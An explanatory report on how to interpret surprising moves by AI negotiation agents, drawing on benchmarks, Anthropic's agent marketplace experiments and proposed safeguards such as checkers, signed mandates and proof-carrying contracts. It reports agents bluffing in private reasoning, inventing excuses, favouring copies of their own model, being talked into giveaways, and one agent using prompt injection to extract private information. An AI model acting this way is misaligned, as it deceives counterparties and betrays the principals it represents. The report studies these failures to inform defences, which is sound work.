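Liang and Xu deliberately left out the profit checks and human approvals that companies use with AI negotiators. With an automatic profit check on every contract, even a weak model should rarely complete a loss-making deal, though it might still propose one.

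### Offers beyond a limit

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TERMS-Bench, a test in which a model bargains with a computer program over a single price. The researchers know the program's limit, urgency and toughness, but the model does not. Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 negotiations. In this test, a critical violation is an offer outside the permitted price range, an offer or acceptance beyond the model's own limit, or an invalid move.

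Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, had no critical violations. The highest critical violation rates were 2.06 percent for Qwen3.6-Plus, 1.5 percent for Grok 4.20 and 1.33 percent for GLM-5.1.

All the violations by these three models occurred in the 600 of the 1,800 negotiations where no price could suit both sides and the right move was to leave. Qwen3.6-Plus committed violations in 37 of those 600, or 6.2 percent, and its rate reached 10 percent against one kind of opponent. Only one of the 37 ended in a deal.

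GPT-4o-mini also had no critical violations on TERMS-Bench, although more than a third of its deals in Liang and Xu's game lost money. This is probably because TERMS-Bench makes it very easy to check whether a deal would lose money. It gives the model its limit as a single number and, when there is an offer to consider, the amount the model would gain by accepting. Zhang and colleagues also ran a commercial version in which profit depended on resale value, delivery costs and overheads, and about a third of the deals GPT-4o-mini closed in that version lost money. A model's slip rate therefore depends on the task, and a model that is safe when haggling over one price may be unsafe with a contract that has several terms.

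Zhang and colleagues record retracted concessions separately, as a less serious error, so the rates above exclude them. Under the rules of TERMS-Bench, a seller may not raise its price and a buyer may not lower its bid. Outside such a test, a negotiator may withdraw a concession on purpose, so a retraction is not always a mistake.

### Refusals that are not slips

The models in Liang and Xu's study routinely made moves that the benchmark equilibrium rules out. The equilibrium predicts agreement after 1.25 rounds on average, but the models took 2.98. For instance, it predicts that the seller will accept at once when the buyer opens, yet negotiations that the buyer opened also lasted about three rounds.

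Most of this extra bargaining can't be a sign of incompetence, because the flagship models took longer than the baseline models (3.25 rounds against 2.75) and reached better contracts. Holding out also increased the seller's earnings. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, bargaining took 2.46 rounds and GPT-5.2 earned 931. With the roles reversed, it took 2.03 rounds and GPT-5-mini earned 680.

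The models departed from the equilibrium in systematic ways. In equilibrium, a seller who opens makes an offer that only a buyer with high demand would accept, but the models proposed 60.5 units on average, close to the midpoint between 40 and 80. Some of the buyers' departures were deliberate bluffs. According to an automatic classification of the models' private reasoning, buyers with high demand tried to pass for buyers with low demand at an average rate of 13.8 percent per negotiation. Across all nine models, bluffing was about twice as common as loss-making deals.

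Whether a demand is surprising also depends on the model making it. Gemini-3-Pro typically opened by claiming 82 to 92 percent of the surplus against other companies' flagship models. When Qwen3-Max played itself, the seller ended up with about 9 percent. A seller's demand for 70 percent would be modest for Gemini-3-Pro and very odd for Qwen3-Max, so a buyer who knows only the theory would misjudge at least one of them.

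### Patience written into the prompt

The prompts in Liang and Xu's game told both sides how quickly a deal lost value for each of them. When the discount factor was 0.9 for the buyer and 0.4 for the seller, buyers got 71 percent of the surplus. When the values were reversed, buyers got 40 percent. In equilibrium, buyers would get 91 and 13 percent, so the models' deals shifted in the predicted direction but stayed much closer to an equal split.

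Liang and Xu found that four factors (patience, the model's tier, the buyer's demand and who went first) together explained only 15 percent of the variation in buyers' shares between deals. They call patience the strongest driver of the division and attribute 90 percent of the explained variation to it, or about 14 percent of the total. A counterpart who knew these factors could predict average results well but individual deals poorly.

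The setting need not be true. Two models can exchange offers within seconds, so the patience in the prompt can differ from what delay really costs the principal, the party the model negotiates for. Liang and Xu tested whether a principal gains by misstating it:

- If the principal's real discount factor was 0.9, all nine models did best as sellers, on average, when the prompt gave the true value.
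- If it was 0.7, seven of the nine did better as sellers when the prompt said 0.9.
- As buyers with a real factor of 0.9, five of the nine did better when the prompt understated their patience. GPT-4o-mini earned 278 more with a setting of 0.7, a large gain in a game where two copies of GPT-5.2 shared about 1,530 per deal.

A model may therefore hold out for 70 because someone typed 0.9 into its prompt, even though its principal is in a hurry. Its holding out is then neither a mistake nor a commitment. In these experiments, however, each side could see the other's setting. It is unclear how much the setting matters when it is secret, as it normally would be.

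Removing all mentions of patience from the prompt lengthened negotiations from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds. When models negotiate, a longer wait may therefore reflect only the wording of the prompt, whereas in the theory of strategic delay it is evidence of what the deal is worth to the other side.

### Tough demands from newer models

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including the more recent GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In its bargaining game, a seller with a private cost and a buyer with a private value exchange up to six messages, the last of which can only accept or refuse. The experimenters varied what each side knew about the other. They scored each negotiation from 0 for no deal to 1 for an equal split, with a 70–30 split scoring 0.84.

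When both sides knew only that a profitable price existed, Grok 4.7 scored 0.71 on average. When both knew the exact cost and value, its score fell to 0.17, which means many talks failed, the deals were extremely lopsided, or both. With exact information, GPT-5.1 also dropped from 0.77 to 0.57, while GPT-6 Sol improved from 0.71 to 0.83 and Claude Opus 5.5 divided the gains evenly.

Claude Opus 5.5 was less moderate in an auction where three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time. Its copies achieved 94.6 percent of the possible gains when they knew only the rankings of values and costs. This fell to 64.1 percent when they had full information, because sellers asked for more than buyers bid in trades that would have benefited both. Grok 4.7's result fell similarly, from 97.4 to 62.1 percent.

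These failures look like overreaching rather than miscalculation. If the models were just miscalculating, exact information about costs and values should have helped them, but it showed each side how far it might push the other. A buyer who receives a very tough demand from such a model should therefore consider what the model knows about his limit before suspecting an error.

### How well models read the other side

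A model that faces an unexpected move also has to interpret it. In TERMS-Bench, the models reported what they believed about the opponent's limit, urgency and toughness. None of the frontier models' beliefs became more accurate over ten rounds, and some became less accurate, even though each round supplied new evidence.

More accurate beliefs did not always help the models. Zhang and colleagues gave some models a summary of the exact Bayesian probabilities in every round. This closed 18 percent of the gap to a near-optimal strategy for Grok 4.20 and 1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, while GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse than before. GPT-4o-mini gained little even from knowing the opponent's true type, so its main weakness was choosing what to do. Claude Opus 4.7 gained a lot from knowing the type, which suggests it handled the remaining uncertainty badly.

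Most models got a smaller share of the surplus from an opponent that played hardball than from one whose prices and messages were noisy. Where a deal was possible and the opponent was under no special time pressure, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 56 percent against hardball and 68 percent against noise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pressure in the opponent's messages works against the models, but much of the difference may arise because a hardball opponent also concedes less. A simple program that ignored all messages and always conceded a tenth of the remaining distance to its limit got 25 percent against hardball and 35 percent against noise, though a program that conceded 30 percent each time did about equally well against both.

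A cleaner comparison is between opponents that set prices by the same rules and differed only in their messages, which either honestly reflected how tough they were or stayed neutral. All 13 models did worse on average when the messages were honest, by up to 6.3 percentage points. So a person who truthfully explains an odd offer to a model can't count on it to draw the right conclusion.

### Whether the same error comes back

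Asking for confirmation helps less if a model repeats its errors, as Althoubi found on exam questions. The negotiation studies provide less direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues ran each scenario once per model, so their rates cannot show whether a model repeats its errors. Liang and Xu ran each condition 15 times, with some randomness in the models' output, and averaged the results. GPT-4o-mini's average of 36 percent could mean that it fails about a third of the time in every condition, or nearly always in a third of them.

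The errors have common patterns. Most of the loss-making deals in Liang and Xu's game happened because buyers overestimated their revenue. A model that makes this mistake once may well repeat it when asked to confirm.

In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) found another regularity with older models. They gave sellers costs between 20 and 40 and recorded the opening price in 100 negotiations each for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sellers with very different costs opened at the same few round numbers, especially 50. A buyer who hears 50 from one of these sellers learns little about its cost, and would probably hear 50 again if the talks restarted.

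Ríos and colleagues also report that final prices closely followed opening offers, with correlations of 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They interpret this as anchoring, a bias towards the first number mentioned. The correlation is weak evidence of bias, since it would be perfect in Rubinstein's equilibrium, where the responder accepts the first offer. The clustering on round numbers is stronger evidence, because a seller's cost should affect its asking price.

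In TERMS-Bench, each model kept much the same bargaining style against all six kinds of opponent. Many departures from theory are therefore probably consistent tendencies of a model and would persist if it were asked again. Repeating identical negotiations and comparing the errors would be a better test of this.

### What to conclude from the model's name

The slips in these studies mostly make a model too generous. The other side cannot see the broken limit and notices only an unusually good offer. Suppose a seller receives such an offer from an AI buyer in a game like Liang and Xu's. Assume, for illustration, that every slip produces an offer of this kind, and that 5 percent of buyers who have not slipped would make it on purpose, perhaps because they urgently need the goods. Using the rates at which each model lost money as a buyer, Bayes' rule gives:

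| Buyer's model | Slip rate as a buyer | Probability that the offer is a slip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10% | 69% |
| Mid-tier models | 0.6% | 11% |
| Flagship models | Up to 0.4% | Up to 8% |

The same offer is almost certainly a mistake if it comes from the weakest model and probably deliberate if it comes from the strongest. The model's role also affects the odds. Sellers face easier arithmetic, and GPT-4o-mini lost money in only about 2 percent of its deals as a seller. At that rate, the probability that the offer was a mistake would be about 32 percent.

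None of the studies measured how often a seller asks for 70 of the 100 by mistake when it means to ask for 50. In the earlier example, where 3 percent of flexible sellers slipped, slips explained 4 percent of the demands for 70. If a flagship model makes tough slips as rarely as generous ones, at a rate of 0.4 percent or less, slips would explain at most 0.6 percent of those demands. The buyer could then all but ignore slips, but the probability that the seller is committed would rise only from 28 to 29 percent.

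These numbers go out of date quickly. None of the four studies tested the strongest public models of December 2026, which were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The pattern across tiers suggests that these models rarely miscalculate a simple contract, but a capable recent model can still break its limit when it should walk away, as Qwen3.6-Plus did. Older and cheaper models also remain in use, and a counterpart often does not know which model it faces.

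All the rates also exclude mistakes in the prompt. Even a model that makes no mistakes of its own will keep asking for the wrong price if its principal mistyped the price.

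## Whose decision an agent's move expresses

When the seller of the machine bargains through an AI agent, the buyer has to work out what she wants and also how well the agent's behaviour reflects it. Suppose he offers 250, and the agent refuses and asks for 270. The seller may have ordered it never to go lower, or the machine may be worth 260 to her. But the refusal may also come from the model's usual style, from an instruction it misread, from an error in that one message, or from a third party who has tampered with it. What happens next gives the buyer some evidence:

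| Why the agent refused | What the buyer is likely to see next | What he should do |
|---|---|---|
| Firm mandate | It refuses every price below 270 but may bargain over delivery or payment dates | Accept, leave, or propose terms the mandate does not cover |
| High private value | The seller also turns down 250 herself and lets him go | Accept if 270 suits him, otherwise leave |
| Habitual style | It gives way after a few rounds, as it does for other sellers | Hold out |
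| Misread instruction | It keeps refusing until the seller checks its instructions | Take the matter to the seller |
| One-off error | It corrects the price when he asks | Ask for confirmation |
| Manipulation | Its position changes abruptly after a message that has nothing to do with the price | Stop, and contact the seller by another route |

A buyer who talks only to the agent cannot tell whether a refusal comes from a firm mandate, a high value or a misread instruction. Suppose 15 percent of such refusals come from a mandate, 10 percent from a high value and 20 percent from a misread instruction, and in the other 55 percent the agent will eventually settle for 250. Holding out is then worth 0.55 × 50 = 27.5 to the buyer, which is less than the 30 he keeps by paying 270, so he should pay 270.

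The buyer's position improves if he can tell the seller herself that he is about to leave. If her agent misread its instructions, she will want to correct the mistake, because she would otherwise lose a gain of 50. Holding out is then worth 0.75 × 50 = 37.5 to him. Asking her whether 270 is right would not work as well, since she could say yes and profit from the mistake.

The seller may not be the only influence on the agent. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that the model's provider, the platform and the tools an agent uses also steer its behaviour, and that each can have its own interests. For example, a platform that earns a commission on the sale price might prefer agents that hold out for a higher price.

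### Agents without authority to concede

Schelling saw an advantage in sending an agent who cannot give way. The principal can give the agent instructions that are visibly hard to change, or send a messenger and stay out of reach until the deadline has passed. The principal can also use an agent with different interests. An insurance company, for example, can threaten to go to court more credibly than a motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect in later claims.

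Hidden instructions are a weaker commitment than visible ones, as the economist Michael Katz explained in 1991. Suppose the buyer in an ultimatum game sends a human agent who earns a fee for getting at least 50 out of 100 and pays a fine for accepting less. A seller who can read this contract will demand only 50. If she can't read it, her demand depends on the contract she expects. If she expects an easy contract and demands 70, an agent with a tough one will refuse, and the buyer will lose the 30 he could have had. Katz showed that, in the simplest cases, hidden contracts lead to the same Nash equilibrium outcomes as bargaining in person.

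But some of those equilibria depend on threats that the agent would carry out, though the buyer himself would not. If the seller expects a tough contract, she demands 50, the fine never applies, and the buyer has no reason to soften the contract. If she demanded 70 anyway, the agent would refuse in order to avoid the fine. Subgame perfection rules out this threat when the buyer bargains for himself, but not when the agent bargains for him.

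Chaim Fershtman and Ehud Kalai (1997) and Levent Koçkesen and Efe Ok (2004) identified conditions under which hidden delegation still works as a commitment. Koçkesen and Ok studied games in which only one side can delegate. They found that delegation is the only equilibrium outcome under some restrictions on what the other side may believe.

Occasional mistakes, or trembles, weaken the case for hidden contracts, because a buyer who secretly softens the contract gains whenever the seller demands 70 by mistake and otherwise loses nothing. Renegotiating with a human agent might cost more than this tiny gain, but the principal of an AI agent only has to edit a prompt. An AI agent's statement that it has no authority to go lower therefore deserves little weight unless the other side can check it. Anthropic has considered having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and rules, according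 to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the *Financial Times*.

Fershtman and Uri Gneezy tested delegation with an ultimatum game in 2001. Responders gained from using a delegate only when the proposer could see the delegate's contract. Proposers who used a delegate also kept more, perhaps because refusing the offer would have punished the delegate too. If that is the reason, the proposers' advantage should disappear when the delegate is software, which loses no pay when a deal fails.

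Committing to a position by delegating to an agent can also hurt both sides. *AI Mediators* (2026) treats the choice of an agent's design as a game and shows that the equilibria of that game can be collectively harmful. One danger is that both principals bind their agents to incompatible demands.

### A market without human approval

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco let AI agents trade their belongings. In December 2025, the company's model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, their prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents' instructions came from these interviews, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service. People could not intervene, and deals did not need their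 approval.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the four, an all-Opus market, was real, and participants did not learn which one until they completed a survey about the results of all four. In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and their principals then met to exchange the goods.

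The choice of model affected prices. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, in markets where the average price was about $20. One employee's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and for $38 when Haiku was. The owner had the same wishes in both markets, but someone who saw only the lower price might have concluded that the owner was desperate to get rid of the bike.

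The participants hardly noticed these differences. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. A principal who cannot tell that her agent is bargaining badly is unlikely to correct it.

Instructions to bargain hard had little measurable effect. Sellers who gave them got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic controlled for asking prices, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who gave such instructions did not pay less either. With only 69 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, an agent's asking price was probably better evidence of what its principal wanted than the agent's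 tone.

### Ping-pong balls and a snowboard

One agent in the experiment offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and explained, truthfully, that its principal had allowed it to buy itself a gift for under $5. Another agent bought a snowboard, which seems an ordinary purchase, but its principal already owned an identical one. A seller judging by appearances would have suspected an error only in the first case.

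The seller's agent had no way to check the explanation for the ping-pong balls, and agents in this experiment made things up. One of them, negotiating a day out with an employee's dog, blamed its late reply on having just moved house. An agent that had bought the balls by mistake could also have invented a generous principal to explain the purchase.

The snowboard purchase does not fit neatly into the table of explanations either. The agent may have followed its instructions correctly and reasoned well about its principal's tastes, since he evidently liked that snowboard. But it apparently lacked one fact that a short interview could easily miss. Asking the principal to confirm the purchase would have revealed the mistake, but asking the agent would not have.

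Missing information was also the main problem in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), in which agents exchanged books for employees in six offices. After a five-minute chat, agents ranked 61 percent of book pairs the same way their principals did, compared with 50 percent expected from random guessing. If an agent turned down one book because it ranked another higher, there was roughly a 39 percent chance that its principal would have preferred the refused book.

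凤凰网 reports that some of the more cooperative agents took books lower on their lists so that every participant would go home with one. The other side could not tell whether such an agent had misjudged its principal's taste or had knowingly accepted a worse book for its principal to help other participants.

### What the principal puts into the prompt

*Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) tested how far an agent's results depend on the person who instructs it. Each participant wrote instructions for a buying agent and a selling agent that would negotiate over a used Toyota Camry. Participants could try out their instructions as often as they liked, and they earned a larger bonus the more their agents gained. The seller could get $18,000 for the car elsewhere and the buyer could get a similar one for $22,000, so they had $4,000 to divide. A separate group negotiated over the same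 car without agents.

All participants had the same goal and the same facts, but results varied at least as much as in negotiations between people. Bronevetsky (2026), summarising a talk by Imas, reports that differences between individual principals accounted for 73 percent of the variation. If the AI agents had removed human differences, only randomness in the model would have caused variation. Measured characteristics such as demographics and negotiating experience explained about 17 percent, and differences between the prompts explained 63 percent. These figures overlap because a person's characteristics also influence what they write.

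The buyer should therefore be careful what he infers from a tough demand. Every principal in this experiment earned more by getting a better price, so the tough agents were tough because of the instructions their principals wrote, not because those principals had more to gain. Imas and colleagues call the skill of writing instructions that serve one's own goals "machine fluency". A seller who lacks it may end up with an agent that insists on 270 when she would accept 250.

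The experiment also suggests that agents favor equal splits less than people do. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by a company that sells simulated buyers, reports equal splits in about 35 percent of deals between people and 14 percent of deals between agents. This difference alone will make many agents' moves surprising to a buyer who expects an equal split because people often settle on one.

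Imas and colleagues found that changing the model made little difference, while Anthropic found in both its experiments that the model mattered more than the instructions. This may be because the car negotiators could rewrite and test a whole strategy, whereas the employees in Project Deal only answered questions in a short interview. Anthropic also compared its strongest model with its smallest, which may have increased the model's effect. A buyer therefore has good reason to attribute a surprising demand to the agent's instructions if a company spent weeks testing the agent, but the model's default behavior is a more likely cause if someone set it up in five minutes.

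### When someone else steers the agent

An agent may also follow instructions from someone who has no right to give them. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that the agent will read, such as a message or a product description. MIT Sloan describes a competition in which participants designed agents for over 180,000 negotiations. In one negotiation, according to 凤凰网, an agent used prompt injection to try to make its opponent reveal private information.

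*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) measured how faithfully open-weight models represent a principal. They succeeded without betraying the principal 6 to 75 percent of the time, depending on the model, and 48 percent of their agreements breached a duty. On average, the most effective form of pressure was an instruction injected into the other side's message, though this was not true for 9 of the 17 models.

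Persistent talk alone can get an agent to concede. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded an AI shopkeeper to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites earlier research in which models gave in to persistent opponents and conceded trades where people would have held out.

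An agent that suddenly gives everything away is therefore more likely to have been manipulated than one that refuses an offer of 250. If an agent's model usually gives in to persistent opponents but the agent keeps refusing through a long argument, someone has probably set it a firm limit. That inference is weaker for the flagship models in Liang and Xu's study, which had no such limit but still held out longer than weaker models. A rival seller could also plant an instruction to refuse, hoping that the buyer will come to him instead. The agent would then turn down offers its principal would welcome, and the buyer could easily think it had misread its instructions.

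### Two agents built on the same model

Many companies build their agents on models from the same few suppliers, so the buyer's and seller's agents may run on the same model and make the same mistakes. Suppose each agent misreads a contract clause 5 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both misread it in 0.25 percent of deals. If the second agent repeats the first one's mistake half the time, both misread it in 2.5 percent of deals.

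When both agents share an error, neither notices anything odd, and the principals discover the mistake only when they try to carry out the contract. Shared errors can reduce surprising moves while making the deals worse. Liang and Xu add that firms can use agents for small contracts that were never worth negotiating individually, which lets a systematic error spread across all of them.

When one copy surprises the other, the model's habits should be a less likely explanation, because both copies have them. The cause is more likely to be something they don't share, such as instructions or private information. But this reasoning requires each agent to know how its own model behaves in the other role, and the evidence on that is discouraging.

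Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents still have trouble treating each other as independent peers with their own goals. In one experiment, several Claude agents had orders to rewrite the same software in different programming languages, and none initially knew about the others. According to Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026), they began to fight within four hours of noticing one another because they had concluded that their rivals were interfering on purpose. The agents had mistaken the effects of their conflicting orders for hostility.

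Copies of a model can also be too friendly to each other. In Project Deal, the agent selling the ping-pong balls expressed delight that they would go to "a fellow Claude". Nobody minded at a price of $3, but a principal with more at stake would not want an agent that favours other copies of its model.

A buyer who shares the seller's model can run it himself in the seller's role. He could tell it in some runs never to go below 270, leave this limit out in others, and count how often it refuses 250 in each case. If it refuses in 90 percent of the runs with the limit and 30 percent of those without, the likelihood ratio is 3. If he had thought the odds of such a limit were 1 to 4, a refusal would raise them to 3 to 4, or a probability of 43 percent. This estimate is less reliable because he has to guess the rest of the seller's prompt, and in the car experiment differences between prompts explained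 most of the variation in results.

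## Rules that help tell commitments from errors

A buyer and seller can agree in advance on procedures under which a mistaken demand and a deliberate one lead to different next moves. A buyer who hears 270 then doesn't have to rely only on estimated probabilities. The simplest procedures are a request to confirm the price and a short period in which either side can withdraw.

### Confirming and withdrawing

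A request to confirm takes one message and exposes most one-off slips, but not bluffs or lasting errors. It works better when sent to someone who does not share the source of the error, such as the seller herself when her agent quoted the price. But asking shows that the price surprised the buyer, and he may lose a bargain if he asks about a low price such as 230. The two sides could avoid this by agreeing to confirm every price more than 10 percent away from recent sales, whichever side it favors, so that a request reveals nothing about the person making it. The rule fails if principals get so many requests that they approve them without reading them.

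A withdrawal period helps when nobody notices the mistake until after the deal, but a party who simply regrets the deal can use it too. Suppose the seller agrees to 250, can withdraw until the next day, and has a one-in-ten chance of an offer of 280 from someone else. If she withdraws whenever that offer comes, she gains 3 on average, while the first buyer loses 5 on average because he misses a gain of 50 one time in ten. A withdrawal fee of 30 would remove her gain. A seller who had typed 205 instead of 250 would still pay the fee to avoid losing 45, but a seller whose slip lost her less than 30 would not.

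A seller who wants the buyer to take 270 as a commitment could give up her right to withdraw. But unless she made that choice herself, it doesn't show that she accepts the consequences, because faulty software can waive the right as easily as it can quote the wrong price.

### Automatic checks

Software can also compare each move with the principal's limits before the other side sees it. Erdogan and colleagues used such a safeguard because Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes tried to accept money-losing offers, even though it had access to its own value or cost. In one negotiation limited to four messages, the safeguard blocked such a deal and both agents got nothing. Returning the message for correction, with time left to reply, might have led to a deal.

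Such checks don't prevent mistaken refusals, because refusing an offer breaks no limit. In another negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller turned down a final price of 26 that would have earned it 3.6, and the talks ended without a trade.

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) propose placing a checking program between the two agents. It would work with Agent2Agent, a standard that Google introduced for messages between AI agents. Every offer would have to state its turn number, the proposed shares and the deadline. If a message broke a firm rule, for instance by changing the deadline, the checker would return it to the sender with an explanation. If an offer was valid but worse for its sender than the previous one, the checker would pass it on with a warning.

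That warning would be hard to use in ordinary haggling, because every concession is worse for its sender than their previous offer. The sample rules also omit the principal's price limit, so a seller's agent could follow them and still make an offer that loses money.

Albayaydh and Zhao tested the idea with two small Llama models that divided two goods, running 30 negotiations for each model under each set of rules. When the models wrote freely, one reached a recorded agreement in 90 percent of negotiations and the other in 93 percent. A fixed message format raised this to 100 percent for both. Adding the checker made results less variable but barely changed the average share of the possible gains, which went from 76 to 78 percent for one model and from 84 to 83 percent for the other.

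The test also showed how a checker can create observation noise. Albayaydh and Zhao reviewed one model's three negotiations recorded as failures and found that two had ended in agreement. Their software had missed the agreements because one agent never wrote "ACCEPT" and another put it on the wrong line. In a live negotiation, the same bug would make an acceptance look like a refusal.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a stricter design. The parties write their agreement in a formal language, and the agent must supply a mathematical proof that each action respects it. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels rated 7 or higher, and send the client's passport only to the consulate. The agent tries to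 book a partner hotel that has no rating yet, and later tries to send the passport elsewhere because a planted message told it to. The Airlock stops both actions without having to determine whether the cause was greed, manipulation or error.

The client therefore learns that the contract allowed an action, but not why the agent chose it. The agent can still waste money in permitted ways, and Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement cannot fix a contract with the wrong terms. If someone enters a limit of 20,000 instead of 2,000, the Airlock will enforce 20,000.

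A seller could also use the same arrangement to strengthen her bargaining position. She could bind her agent never to accept less than 270, let the buyer inspect the contract, and make herself unreachable until the deadline. This would be a visible commitment in Schelling's sense, and it would be just as binding if the contract contained a typing error.

### Signed mandates

Some payment systems already record what a principal has authorised. In AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, a mandate is a digital record with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later tampering. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, describes mandates as a record of what the user has authorised an agent to do. An earlier version of AP2 had an Intent Mandate, which set the conditions for purchases made in the user's absence, and a Cart Mandate, which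 recorded approval of a particular set of items. The current version has a Checkout Mandate, which the merchant receives, and a Payment Mandate. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate states the user's constraints before the agent has settled on a purchase.

A signed mandate can reveal that an agent has misread an instruction. If the seller signed a minimum of 250 and her agent refuses everything below 270, a buyer who has seen the mandate can point out the difference. But he would then know her minimum and offer exactly 250. A cryptographic proof can reduce this problem by showing that a price is within the limit without revealing the limit.

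The signature proves that the seller approved the document, but it doesn't prove that she meant every figure in it or gave her agent no other instructions. She could sign a tough mandate for the buyer to see and privately allow her agent to accept less. The buyer can treat a mandate as evidence of commitment only if the buyer knows that the seller cannot replace it.

### What a proof has to cover

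*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) separates two things a seller's agent might prove. Signal attestation proves what information the agent had about the buyer's likely value for the item. Execution attestation proves that the agent followed its declared pricing rule.

In Xie's model, the seller's agent promises to leave the buyer a share η of the item's value, as the seller's agent estimates it. The buyer's agent insists on a share σ of the value, as it estimates the value itself. With estimates mS and mB, a deal requires

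(1 − η)mS ≤ (1 − σ)mB.

Two agents with the same fairness rule can fail to agree. If the rule gives the buyer 20 percent, trade fails whenever the seller's agent has the higher estimate.

One of Xie's numerical examples, scaled up, shows what proof can do. An item is worth either 100 or 300 to the buyer, with equal probability. The seller's agent receives a signal of the value that is right 78 percent of the time, and the buyer's agent receives one that is right 72 percent of the time. After a high signal, the seller's agent estimates the value at 256 and asks for 205. The buyer's agent responds as follows:

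| Buyer's signal | Highest price without proof | Highest price after proof of the seller's signal | Result at 205 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 195 | 224 | Proof restores the trade |
| Low | 125 | 173 | No trade either way |

Verification helps only when it settles the point that is stopping the deal. If the buyer's agent relies only on its own estimate, proof that the seller's agent followed its rule would not change either limit. A more sophisticated buyer's agent that knew the rule could work backwards from 205 to 256 and infer the high signal. It would then need proof only that the seller's agent had followed the rule, and evidence about the signal would add nothing.

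Proof can also lead principals to give their agents more relaxed instructions. In another of Xie's examples, without proof, the seller lets her agent charge whatever earns most, and the buyer demands at least 25 percent of the value. With proof of restraint, the seller limits her agent, and the buyer asks for only 5 percent. The seller's payoff rises by 29 percent before the cost of the proof. Xie chose the numbers to show that such a shift is possible, so they are little evidence of how common it would be.

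Sellers can misuse proof by disclosing only signals that justify a high price. Proof that a rule ran correctly also doesn't show that the rule itself was sound. In Xie's model, which has no accidental errors, an excessive offer that the buyer can trace to the seller damages their relationship even if he rejects it, because it shows that she was willing to exploit him. A mistyped price would do the same damage unless she could prove that she had broken her rule by accident.

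### Programs that read each other

If both principals send programs and each program can read the other, neither principal has to rely on promises. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this setup in 2004 for the prisoner's dilemma. In his solution, described in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018), both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the opponent's program is an exact copy of it and otherwise defects. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

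A bargaining version would accept an equal split with an exact copy of itself and insist on 70 against any other program. A principal who submits a different program can get at most 30, so both prefer to submit the same one. But programs that name a 60–40 split can also form an equilibrium, so the principals still have to agree on which program to use.

A small bug can break the arrangement. If one copy contains an extra space, the texts differ, both programs insist on 70 and the principals lose the whole 100. To each side, the other's refusal looks exactly like stubbornness. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run the opponent's program instead of comparing its text, so that two programs that act the same get the same treatment.

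Oesterheld's own program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates what the opponent would do against it and copies the result. The random cooperation stops the two programs from simulating each other forever. An extra space now does no harm, but errors in behaviour can build up along the chain of simulations. Suppose each run has a 1 percent chance of turning cooperation into defection. The probability q of cooperation then satisfies

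q = 0.99 × [ε + (1 − ε)q].

With ε at 5 percent, q is only 83 percent, because a chain averages about 20 runs. Raising ε to 20 percent shortens the chain and raises q to 95 percent, but a program that always defects can then exploit the cooperator 20 percent of the time instead of 5. An opponent can also search readable code for bugs to exploit.

### Making failed threats less harmful

Other proposals aim to limit the damage when threats fail. Suppose a buyer threatens to post a hostile review, which would cost the seller 60, unless she cuts her price by 40. She could give her bargaining agent a surrogate goal, an added goal that makes it treat a review on a page nobody reads as if it would also cost her 60. The buyer could then threaten to post there instead. If the agent refuses and he carries out the threat, she loses nothing. Tobias Baumann proposed surrogate goals in 2018 as a way to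 deflect threats against AI systems.

The buyer must believe that the agent really cares about the unread page, and he must find the new threat at least as useful as the old one. The agent should also be no quicker to give in, or the seller will attract more threats. If a bug makes the agent value the page at 600 instead of 60, it will make large concessions to protect something worthless. But if a bug in the buyer's software posts the review by accident, the surrogate goal works well, because the accident harms nobody.

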